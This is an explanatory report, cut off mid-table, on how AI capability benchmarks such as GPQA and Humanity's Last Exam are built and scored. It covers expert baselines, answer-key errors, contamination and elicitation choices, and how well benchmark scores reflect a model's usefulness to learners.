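# Capability elicitation, expert-level benchmarks and how useful an AI model is to a learner

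## What could "useful to a learner" mean, and what can be measured?

Capability evaluation means testing what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Many of the AI systems that people now use for study and office work are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Evaluators compare these models mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Some benchmarks contain school problems, and others contain questions that only specialists can answer. One might expect a model that scores well on a hard benchmark to also be useful to someone who wants to learn the subject.

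That supposition has several steps, which evaluators can test separately. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluations, which concern what a system can and cannot do, from impact evaluations, which typically involve human subjects, treat the system's help as an intervention and measure its effect. An example from a statistics course shows the difference.

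### A question about a regression

A student has data on 400 credit card holders and wants to know how card debt relates to income. Regression fits a straight line through such data, or a flat surface if there are two explanatory variables. Each variable's coefficient is the average change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit increase in that variable. With income alone, the coefficient is +6.05, so each extra $1,000 of income goes with about $6 more debt. When the student adds each person's credit limit, the income coefficient becomes −7.66. The student asks an AI model why the sign changed.

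The numbers come from ModernDive's *Multiple Regression*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook that uses simulated data. People with high incomes in these data also tend to have high credit limits (a correlation of 0.792, where 1 is a perfect match), and debt is much more strongly correlated with credit limit (0.862) than with income (0.464). The income coefficient therefore also reflects the credit limit when income is the only predictor in the regression. Adding the credit limit as a predictor makes the income coefficient a comparison between people with the same limit, among whom higher earners owe less.

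The arithmetic is short. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, give the formula for a coefficient in standardised units:

β₁ = (r_y1 − r_12 × r_y2) / (1 − r_12²)

Here r_y1 is the correlation of debt with income, r_y2 that of debt with credit limit, and r_12 that of income with credit limit. The denominator is always positive, so the fraction has the same sign as the numerator, 0.464 − 0.792 × 0.862, which is negative. The fraction is −0.587. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of debt (459.8) divided by that of income (35.2) converts it back to dollars and gives −7.66, the textbook's figure.

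A statistician would probably add that the arithmetic does not settle which coefficient the student should report. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* (Arah, 2008) treats that as a causal question, and an example from Tu and colleagues shows why. In their simulated data on 1,000 men, high blood pressure was less common among men with a low birth weight than among the others (27.2% against 36.2%). But when the men were divided by adult weight, it was more common among those with a low birth weight in both the lighter group (23.1% against 19.9%) and the heavier group (56.9% against 55.0%). Whether to divide them that way depends on what causes what, and several causal accounts fit the same data equally well. The statistician would probably also warn that a change of sign can be a symptom of a badly specified model, such as one that fits a straight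 line to a curved relationship, as UCLA OARC's *Why don't my regression coefficients make sense* explains.

Even this simple question has a short correct answer and a fuller one, and the grader has to decide in advance which earns the point.

### Model-alone score, assisted score and retained learning

An evaluator can give the model the whole question, with all the correlations, and mark the reply without involving a student. The share of correct replies over many such questions is the **model-alone score**.

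The **assisted score** is how often a person answers correctly while using the model. The person writes the prompt, reads the reply and hands in an answer, and each step can go wrong.

**Retained learning** is what the student can do later without the model, compared with people who learned another way. The ModernDive data has a suitable next problem. Age has almost no correlation with debt (0.002), but its coefficient is −2.35 once credit rating is also in the regression. A student who understood the income case, rather than just copying a paragraph about credit limits, can work out why without the model: credit rating has a strong correlation with debt and a slight one with age, so the numerator of the formula is again negative.

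In this invented example, a teacher randomly divides 300 students into three groups of 100. One group works on the income question with Model A, one with Model B, and one with only the textbook chapter. A week later, all the students answer the age question without help.

| Invented figures | Model-alone score | Assisted score (textbook group: score with the book) | Correct a week later, without help |
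|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 84% | 41% |
| Model B | 88% | 76% | 63% |
| Textbook only | – | 62% | 55% |

Model A writes a finished explanation straight away. It is right in 86 of the 100 conversations, less often than in the direct test, because some students forget to mention that they added the credit limit. Of the 86 students who receive a correct explanation, 80 hand in a correct answer and 6 garble it. Of the 14 who receive a wrong one, 4 notice and work out the right answer, so 84 students hand in a correct answer in total. But most of the students pasted the reply, and a week later only 41 can explain the age coefficient.

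Model B makes more mistakes than Model A, but it asks the student to check how income and credit limit are related before explaining. Its group does worse on the day and better a week later. Model A is eight points ahead on the model-alone score, but a week later its students are 22 points behind Model B's and 14 behind those who used the book. This invented case shows only that the two results can occur together. Only trials with real students can establish how large such gaps are in practice, or whether they usually run in this direction.

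### Two meanings of "textbook"

Without a baseline, or reference point for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether 10% on a test is a strong or a poor result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes this point. Keller, Steed and Bergman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline.

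The phrase "measured against a textbook" can describe two different designs. In one, the textbook supplies the questions. The evaluator gives the model ModernDive's exercises and compares its replies with the printed solutions. This kind of borrowing is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% used human exams or other pre-existing sources. The result is a model-alone score on textbook material. That score may be too high, because the exercises and their solutions are on the open web and may have been in the model's training data, a problem that evaluators call contamination.

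In the other design, the textbook is what the learner would otherwise have used. Some students get the model, comparable students get only the textbook, and the evaluator subtracts the textbook group's score from the model group's. The difference is the model's **uplift** over the textbook. In the invented trial, Model A's uplift is 84 − 62 = 22 percentage points. The Network similarly describes human uplift studies as comparisons with a "status quo" such as an internet search.

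The two designs can give opposite impressions of the same model. ModernDive clearly explains the sign change right beside the two equations, so a model could answer every exercise in the chapter correctly and still provide no uplift to a student who has that page open. A weaker model could help a student a good deal if they have the book but don't know which chapter to look in. The measured uplift therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator gives students as the alternative to the model: a book open at the right page, a whole shelf of books, or a search engine that may or may not lead to ModernDive.

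### Two meanings of "expert level"

"Expert level" is also ambiguous. Most often it means that the questions are so difficult that only people with long training can answer them. The relevant comparison is then the expert baseline, which is the score human specialists get on the same questions under stated conditions.

"Useful to a learner" can also describe the quality of the help. The regression question is not hard for a statistician, and an introductory textbook answers it. But a good statistician helping the student would also ask what the analysis is for, check a scatter plot for a curve, and perhaps notice the real misunderstanding, which is that the student takes a coefficient to be a fixed property of income. To find out whether a model helps as well as that, an evaluator would have to compare students who have the model with students who have the statistician, because asking the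 model harder questions would not measure this.

Neither meaning implies the other. A model might solve research problems in statistics but explain them in notation that a beginner cannot read. A model that fails those problems might still be adequate for a first-year course.

### Test conditions, and what a score is evidence for

Two evaluators can give the same model the same question and record different scores. One might paste in only the question, while the other rewrites the instructions until the model responds well, gives it more time to reason, lets it run statistical software and allows it several tries. These steps are examples of **elicitation**, which is everything an evaluator does after training to draw out a model's best performance. A **scaffold** is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a procedure for working in steps. With a suitable scaffold, the model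 could fit both regressions itself and check its explanation against the coefficients. If an evaluator leaves out this kind of help, the score may understate what the model can do, which is called under-elicitation.

The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The Network advises evaluators who want to know about typical performance to make sure that what they observe reflects how the model would perform in practice. Most students type a sentence or two into a chat window, so a score that took a week of prompt tuning is good evidence about the model's limits but weaker evidence about the answers those students will get.

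This concern is called **construct validity**, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares a model's capability with a person's height, which a tape measure gives directly. Evaluators have no such instrument for mathematical reasoning, so they have to infer it from performance on tasks. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, to show the parts of this inference. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A flaw in any part undermines the claim that the benchmark measures the ability. For instance, questions from an exam that forbids calculators have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on them does not predict success with awkward numbers.

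Their review suggests that benchmark authors often leave these links unexamined. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles come from academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so they do not cover the newest benchmarks. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately, so the figures are best treated as rough.

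One way to check validity is to look at correlations between tests. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other no better than with a geography quiz, it is hard to argue that they measure anything specifically mathematical. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that scores are in fact highly correlated even across nominally different domains. Companies may be improving every domain at once, or models may have some general factor of ability, a little like IQ in people. If there is a general factor, we have some reason to expect a model with high overall scores to explain regressions well too. But it would still be weak evidence about assisted scores or retained learning, which also depend on what the student does.

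Whether a test is valid therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. A set of regression questions can be good evidence that a model knows statistics but almost no evidence that it can teach the subject.

### Who needs which measurement

Laboratories and governments mostly want to know about risk. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would call for special safeguards, such as significantly helping people with only a basic technical background to make weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, describes how developers look for these capabilities. They start with benchmarks, which are quick. If a new model scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe, benchmarks may be enough. Otherwise, the developer can measure uplift by having novices,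 people with little or no training in the subject, attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model. The result depends heavily on what people could use instead of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, so information that anyone can find in a library counts for little. Whether people retain what they learn hardly matters here, since a person who intends harm can keep the model open throughout.

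Methods for measuring how useful a model is to a learner are less settled than methods for scoring the model alone. The Network, which has ten members including the European Union, Japan and the United States, limits its guidance to automated tests and excludes human uplift studies. Keller and colleagues list whether AI can help people carry out realistic laboratory work as one of the field's open problems.

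A firm that wants to hand over a task completely needs the model-alone score, measured under conditions close to its own. But according to Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, and they need the assisted score. Epoch AI gives the example of a less-skilled technician who uses a model's instructions to repair a factory machine. If the machine runs again, the employer may not mind that the technician could not do the repair alone tomorrow, though an employer who is training apprentices would.

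Schools have the strongest interest in retained learning. The International AI Safety Report defines cognitive offloading as reducing one's own mental effort by delegating it to other people or external systems. This is harmless when the delegated work is not what the lesson is meant to teach. A statistics teacher can let students leave the arithmetic to software, as ModernDive does, but the course exists to teach the explanation of the sign change.

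What is useful to a learner depends on the occasion. For a biology student who wants one correct sentence for a lab report, a high assisted score may be enough. If the same student has an exam next month, they need to understand the material themselves. The conversation doesn't show whether they do, because it is easy to mistake a good explanation on the screen for one's own understanding. The student can check by closing the chat and trying the question about age.

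## How are expert-level tests written, and what does "expert level" mean on them?

An expert-level question takes more work to write than the question about card debt, which any statistics lecturer could have written. Someone has to check both that specialists can answer it and that other capable people cannot. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues built GPQA (2023) around these two checks. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its full title describes them as "graduate-level" and "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them.

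### How a question got into GPQA

Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the guide to a UK government software package that runs the test, includes one of the physics questions. Two quantum states last about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to pick an energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart clearly. A state that lasts briefly has a slightly blurred energy. The blur is roughly ħ (a constant of nature, 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by the lifetime, which gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the other. Of the four options, only 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is larger than the blur. The solution takes one line of arithmetic, but someone who doesn't know the relation between lifetime and energy may not know what to search for.

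A specialist who had a doctorate in the field, or was working towards one, wrote each GPQA question, its answer options and an explanation of the right answer. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it, so a chemist might get a physics question. These outsiders could use the web freely, but not a language model, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Rein and colleagues paid writers a bonus when the other specialists answered correctly and when the outsiders failed, so a question that was merely confusing earned less.

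The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. After seeing the explanations, some specialists realised they had made clear mistakes. Discounting those mistakes raises their accuracy to 74%, according to the benchmark catalogue Labindex. This correction is reasonable for checking whether the questions have sound answers, but it favours people in comparisons with models, because models' careless mistakes still count.

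Most evaluators now use only 198 of the questions, the Diamond set. Rein and colleagues selected those that both specialists had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had got wrong. The specialists' accuracy on the set is 81.3% rather than 100% because a question could also qualify if a specialist answered wrongly but then recognised the mistake. That figure is probably still too high for specialists in general. Questions were selected using these specialists' own answers, so the set favours questions they guessed correctly, and a fresh group would probably score lower. The outsiders' accuracy is biased downwards because the selection favoured questions they had got wrong.

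### Exam questions, and questions that models failed

Older benchmarks reused existing questions. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU, 2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had students collect questions on 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 90%, using the results of top exam candidates where they had them and informed guesses where they didn't.

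Exam questions have the advantage that many people have sat the exam, so the pass mark is a useful standard for people. It is less useful for a model, because examiners can assume that a medical candidate has also spent years around patients and don't need to test everything a doctor has to be able to do. Bean and colleagues also point out that models are sensitive to small changes of wording, while an exam for people is unlikely to repeat a question in several phrasings. A benchmark that copies the exam therefore misses this weakness, which human candidates mostly lack.

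The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a successor to tests such as MMLU, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU by the time the paper appeared. HLE has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists competing for $500,000 in prizes.

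The selection process was almost the reverse of GPQA's. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that might be a guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these down to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set, keeping some questions private.

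GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on HLE, partly because its questions were chosen from ones those models had failed. GPT-5, which came out after the test, scored 25.3%. A question's inclusion in HLE is therefore good evidence that it was hard for the models of late 2024, but weaker evidence of how hard it is for people. One question is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A bird anatomist might know the answer immediately, but a brilliant physicist would have no way to work it out. Other questions need long derivations, especially in mathematics, which makes up 41% of the test.

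GPQA bases its "expert level" label on a comparison between two groups of people who attempted the questions. HLE bases the label mainly on who wrote its questions, and its published results don't include a score for a group of specialists.

### Tests of practical work

LAB-Bench (2024) consists of tasks closer to a biologist's daily work than exam questions are, such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, looking up a database entry or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. For the troubleshooting questions, a writer takes a working procedure, introduces an error that would clearly spoil the result, and describes that result. The model has to find the error. Here "expert level" means work that trained people do, much of it routine for them.

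LAB-Bench was made easier in some ways to suit the models of its day, with multiple-choice answers and figures already cut out of their articles. Models have since come close to the maximum score on parts of it and passed the human score on one part, experiment planning. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor with more than 1,900 tasks, repeats the original caveats about the human score on experiment planning.

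The new version covers much the same skills, but the model mostly has to write its own answer. Questions about figures and tables come in three forms: the model receives the image, receives the whole article and has to find the right figure, or has to find the article as well. Accuracy falls at each step. On the task families that both versions share, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one. Some of the apparent near-expert performance therefore depended on someone else having already found the right document and listed the possible answers. The model's task is easier when a student asks about a figure in a paper they have open than when they only half remember the paper.

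Liu, Ho and colleagues moved further from the exam format in *LifeSciBench*, a project of OpenAI and Tacit Labs. They had 173 scientists write 750 open-ended tasks. Each writer had a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. A grader marks each reply against about 25 criteria, with points for steps and caveats as well as conclusions, and a reply passes if it earns 70% of the points. The best of five models, OpenAI's specialised GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks.

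Another 453 scientists, with an average of 12 years in their fields, reviewed the tasks, and nearly all agreed that the tasks were realistic. This supports the claim that the tasks are expert work, but the reviewers didn't attempt them, so their ratings don't show what a typical expert would score. The model's 36.1% therefore doesn't show that it is worse than a scientist, because a scientist working alone, outside their own speciality and in a single attempt, might also often miss the 70% mark.

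### How the choice of experts can reverse the result

An expert baseline can vary enough that the same model is above one version and below another, as GPQA shows. In the following table, an invented model gets 70% on both the full set and the Diamond set. The third row assumes that three specialists vote and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is then 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or about 72%.

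| Comparison group on GPQA | Human score | Model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsiders with web access | 34% | above |
| Specialists, as they answered | 65% | above |
| Majority of three such specialists (calculated) | 72% | below |
| Specialists, clear mistakes discounted | 74% | below |
| Specialists on the Diamond questions | 81.3% | below |

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by a company that tests models, lists the 65% expert figure beside Diamond scores, while Labindex gives an expert figure of 81.3% for the same questions. Whether a model that scores 70% appears to beat the experts therefore depends on which website the reader uses.

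A doctorate alone does not make someone an expert on these tests. GPQA's outsiders were highly educated scientists, and they got about a third of the questions right. If an evaluator gave scientists with PhDs equal numbers of questions from all three GPQA subjects, and they scored 65% in their own subject and 34% in the other two, their average would be 44%. A model that scored 50% could then accurately be described as above PhD scientists and as well below a physicist on physics. The mismatch can be worse on HLE, because no one specializes in more than a few of its hundred-odd subjects.

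Experts' scores also depend on their working conditions. A specialist with ten minutes per question may do much worse than one with an hour, and someone who earns a flat fee per question has a reason to hurry. If unhurried specialists would score 65% and hurried ones 50%, a model at 58% would beat only the hurried ones. The resources experts can use can have a larger effect. Some *LABBench2* tasks involve DNA sequences of 3,000 letters or more, which biologists normally handle with special software. Testing biologists without that software would reveal little about how they perform at work, and a fair comparison would also have to settle which tools the model gets.

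When only a few specialists take the test, one unusually good or bad specialist can move the average past the model's score, and the choice of questions adds more chance variation. The human score also depends on how the evaluator combines the specialists' answers, as the voting example shows. If a question counts as solved when any of the three specialists gets it right, the same independence assumption gives a score of 96%.

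Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers would report most of this information, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and the resources available to them. Developers would also report any differences between the human test and the model's, and justify the summary figure if it is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. A developer with no human baseline would explain why and offer another point of reference.

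In practice, reports fell short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with it and found noticeable differences. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text, and found that 49 had a human baseline but only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

### When the answer key is wrong

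A score also depends on which answers the evaluator counts as correct. HLE filtered out questions that models could answer, which made questions with a wrong answer in the key more likely to get through. Suppose contributors test 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models solve four fifths of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps almost all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. In this hypothetical case, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

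Human reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but they did not have to verify a full solution on HLE if that would take more than five minutes. Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research assistants, used their own AI search tool and human experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), they reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), they found support for only about half of the answers and classed the remaining fifth as disputed.

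One of their examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Researchers have made only five atoms of it, chemists predict it would be a solid rather than a gas, and surveys of the Earth's noble gases do not include it. The question is hard mainly because it is difficult to guess what its writer had in mind.

HLE's organisers ran their own checks and got lower figures. In an audit of 200 questions, students from leading US universities worked out full solutions and discussed disagreements with the question writers and the organisers. From this, the organisers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the estimate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. The organisers also argue that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments, so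 a literature search can't confirm them, and that some multiple-choice questions only require the most plausible option.

That defence is partly reasonable, since an unpublished result can be true. But it does little to justify answers that contradict the published literature. An evaluator who cannot check an answer also cannot tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong when the two disagree.

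In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, checked all of HLE using experts and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs affected only the written explanation, which plays no part in scoring, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the expertise to decide, so the 73% of questions that were repaired or left uncertain can't all be counted as faulty.

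The score changes give a better idea of how many questions needed correcting. On the questions without images, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of this set (9.95 / 38.04). Most of the other models' figures give the same result. Around a quarter of the questions therefore needed a correction that could affect the score, though some corrections only fixed notation.

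The corrections barely changed the order of the models. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first as its score rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and the models below it also kept their places. Epoch AI saw a similar result with FrontierMath, its collection of advanced mathematics problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI gave a known error rate of 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. A later audit corrected 42% of the problems, and scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. Wrong answer keys seem to do less harm to comparisons between models than to comparisons between a model and human experts, because the second kind depends on how high the score is.

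They also distort measurements of overconfidence. HLE's organisers had each model state how sure it was of its answers and found that models were often confidently wrong. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 63 to 28, so some of the apparent overconfidence was confidence in right answers that had been marked wrong.

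### Questions that a model has already seen

Even with a perfect answer key, a test can't reliably measure a model's ability if the model has encountered the questions elsewhere. This contamination can come from the training data or, if the model has a search tool, from the web during the test. For example, the physics question above appears with its four options in public software documentation, so a new model could answer it correctly from memory.

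This can happen without cheating, because developers train on huge collections of web text and people discuss popular benchmarks online. If developers keep the training methods that raise a particular score, models also gradually become suited to that test, even if they never see its questions. Bean and colleagues compare this to using the same practice exam over and over. The human specialists in the baseline had no such preparation, so contamination biases the comparison in the model's favour.

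One way to look for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is to write new questions of the same type. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and some models scored significantly lower on the new questions. Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. They recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

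HLE uses a private set of questions to check whether models have adapted to the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones probably has. The organisers also looked for questions that models answered correctly with a search tool but not without it, and removed those that were easy to look up. Scores stayed about the same afterwards, which suggests that easy lookups had not raised them much at that point. But developers have had access to the public questions ever since, so the organisers list later models separately.

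### What the questions represent

Even if the answer key is right and the model has never seen the questions, it is unclear how far the score applies beyond them. Bean and colleagues attribute part of this problem of construct validity to how the questions are chosen. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 39.3% relied at least partly on material that was easy to obtain, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Although 78.2% defined the ability they were meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested.

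GPQA and HLE avoid the first fault, since specialists wrote their questions for the purpose. But neither is a representative sample of a subject. GPQA selected questions that separate specialists from outsiders, and HLE selected questions that models got wrong. Most of a chemistry student's questions would be excluded from both, because they are too easy to look up or too easy for a model. A low score on HLE is therefore not evidence that a model would often be wrong about undergraduate chemistry.

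Developers often give scores labels that are broader than the tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and GPQA Diamond was among the few in wide use. The makers of tests of "general knowledge application" mostly claimed to measure general knowledge or reasoning, but their questions came largely from science and engineering, and above all from mathematics. Someone who reads in such an announcement that a model has reached expert level may reasonably think this includes law or history, but GPQA has no questions on either subject.

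### Scores near the maximum

By late 2026, GPQA Diamond was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, well above the specialists' 81.3%. *GPQA Diamond* from Vals AI, another testing company, marks the benchmark as archived because scores have saturated. Its final ranking, from September 2026, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. One question out of 198 is worth half a point, so first and third place are a question and a half apart. The same Gemini model had 94.1% in Artificial Analysis' June ranking, so its scores from the two testers differ by more than first and third place do in Vals AI's ranking.

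Errors in the answer key make the last few points even harder to interpret. Labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A score of 96.3% means about seven misses. Even if every miss was on an invalid question, GPT-6 Astra gave the expected answer to about nine others that supposedly have no sound answer. Guessing on all 16 would have matched the key about four times. Perhaps fewer questions are invalid than estimated, or the expected answer to a flawed question can still be fairly obvious. The model may also have seen some of the answers. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a rise from 96% to 98% would not clearly mean that a model had improved at science.

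Scores on HLE had more room to rise when Zhai and colleagues tested models on it in early 2026, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. HLE's organisers expect scores on it to reach the limit set by its errors too. They plan for researchers to move then to HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions. If 15.4% of the answers are wrong, a model that is always right would score about 85%.

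A saturated test still has some uses. A new model that scores 60% on GPQA Diamond clearly lacks something that the leading models have. Artificial Analysis also plots scores against cost and time, which shows how cheaply or quickly a model reaches a given level. For a student, the most useful information may be that a small, inexpensive model now answers such questions about as well as a large one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, is third in that ranking with 95.3%.

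Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a useful new benchmark for the strongest models must drop at least one feature of the older ones, which used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that experts could do in several hours. A new benchmark could include pictures. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and had models match each part to a step in the manual, the best models scored about 40%. It could also use much longer tasks, or work that only a human judge can assess, as *LifeSciBench* does in part with its long marking lists. Or it could use problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a computer can check, such as the open problems in mathematics that Epoch AI has collected for this purpose. These problems can't have an expert baseline, because no expert has solved them.

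## Which choices in running a test change the score?

An evaluator who has chosen a benchmark still has to decide how to ask the questions, what help to give the model and how to read its replies. Some of these choices change the score by no more than chance does, while others change it by 20 percentage points or more.

### Wording and answer format

The evaluator puts each GPQA Diamond question in a template, a fixed text that includes an instruction to answer and usually the required answer format. The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is. Epoch AI found that four popular testing packages used different templates, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It then tested gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences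 were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

Published scores on this test are also fairly close to independent results. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models with its own results and found no statistically significant differences. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's announcement and 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs. However, the comparison could only have detected gaps of roughly four to six points or more, and six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's.

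Format matters more for weak models. Epoch AI gives no points for a GPQA Diamond answer that isn't in the required format. Three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often failed to follow the format. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but it couldn't tell which ones were responsible because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

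### Worked examples in the prompt

An evaluator can put a few solved questions before the real one to show the model, without further training, what kind of answer to give. Such examples used to help a great deal. They may still help weaker models, but they may now do little for strong ones, even when they include full reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a 2025 paper, found that strong models tend to ignore the reasoning and that the examples mainly bring the output into the expected format.

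Adding solved examples to the prompt can even lower the score. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 downloadable models grade-school math problems from GSM8K and asked for only the final answer. Adding five solved problems, with answers but no working, reduced accuracy by 5.67 points on average. Without the examples, the models wrote long replies to 43.7% of the problems, often working through the calculation despite the instruction. With the examples, that share fell to 4.0%. When the researchers cut every reply short so that no model could reason in writing, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples helped the models answer immediately, but also made the models less likely to work through the problem, which would have helped more.

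### Thinking time

A model produces text piece by piece and can use what it has already written, so writing down intermediate steps gives it more to work with when it reaches the answer. Evaluators use chain-of-thought prompting to get the model to write these steps, and the classic instruction is "Let's think step by step".

Having a model write out its steps before answering helps more in some subjects than in others. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects, written steps barely changed accuracy unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

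Even in mathematics, the instruction to reason step by step now adds little for strong models, because they reason in writing anyway. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, on competition problems with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its score by 2.7 points over asking for only the answer. But when the researchers began the answer for the model and stopped it a few words later, the gain from step-by-step reasoning was 16.0 points. When asked for only the answer, the model had given long replies to 79% of the problems. If those replies already had the full benefit of reasoning, the instruction could help only on the other 21%, for a gain of about 3.4 points (0.21 × 16.0), close to the measured 2.7.

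Evaluators can also let the model work for longer. They measure this in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), gave six models far larger token budgets than usual. The models could also submit an answer, think again and submit another. The study counted a problem as solved if any submission was right.

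| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (specialist questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 |
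| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 |

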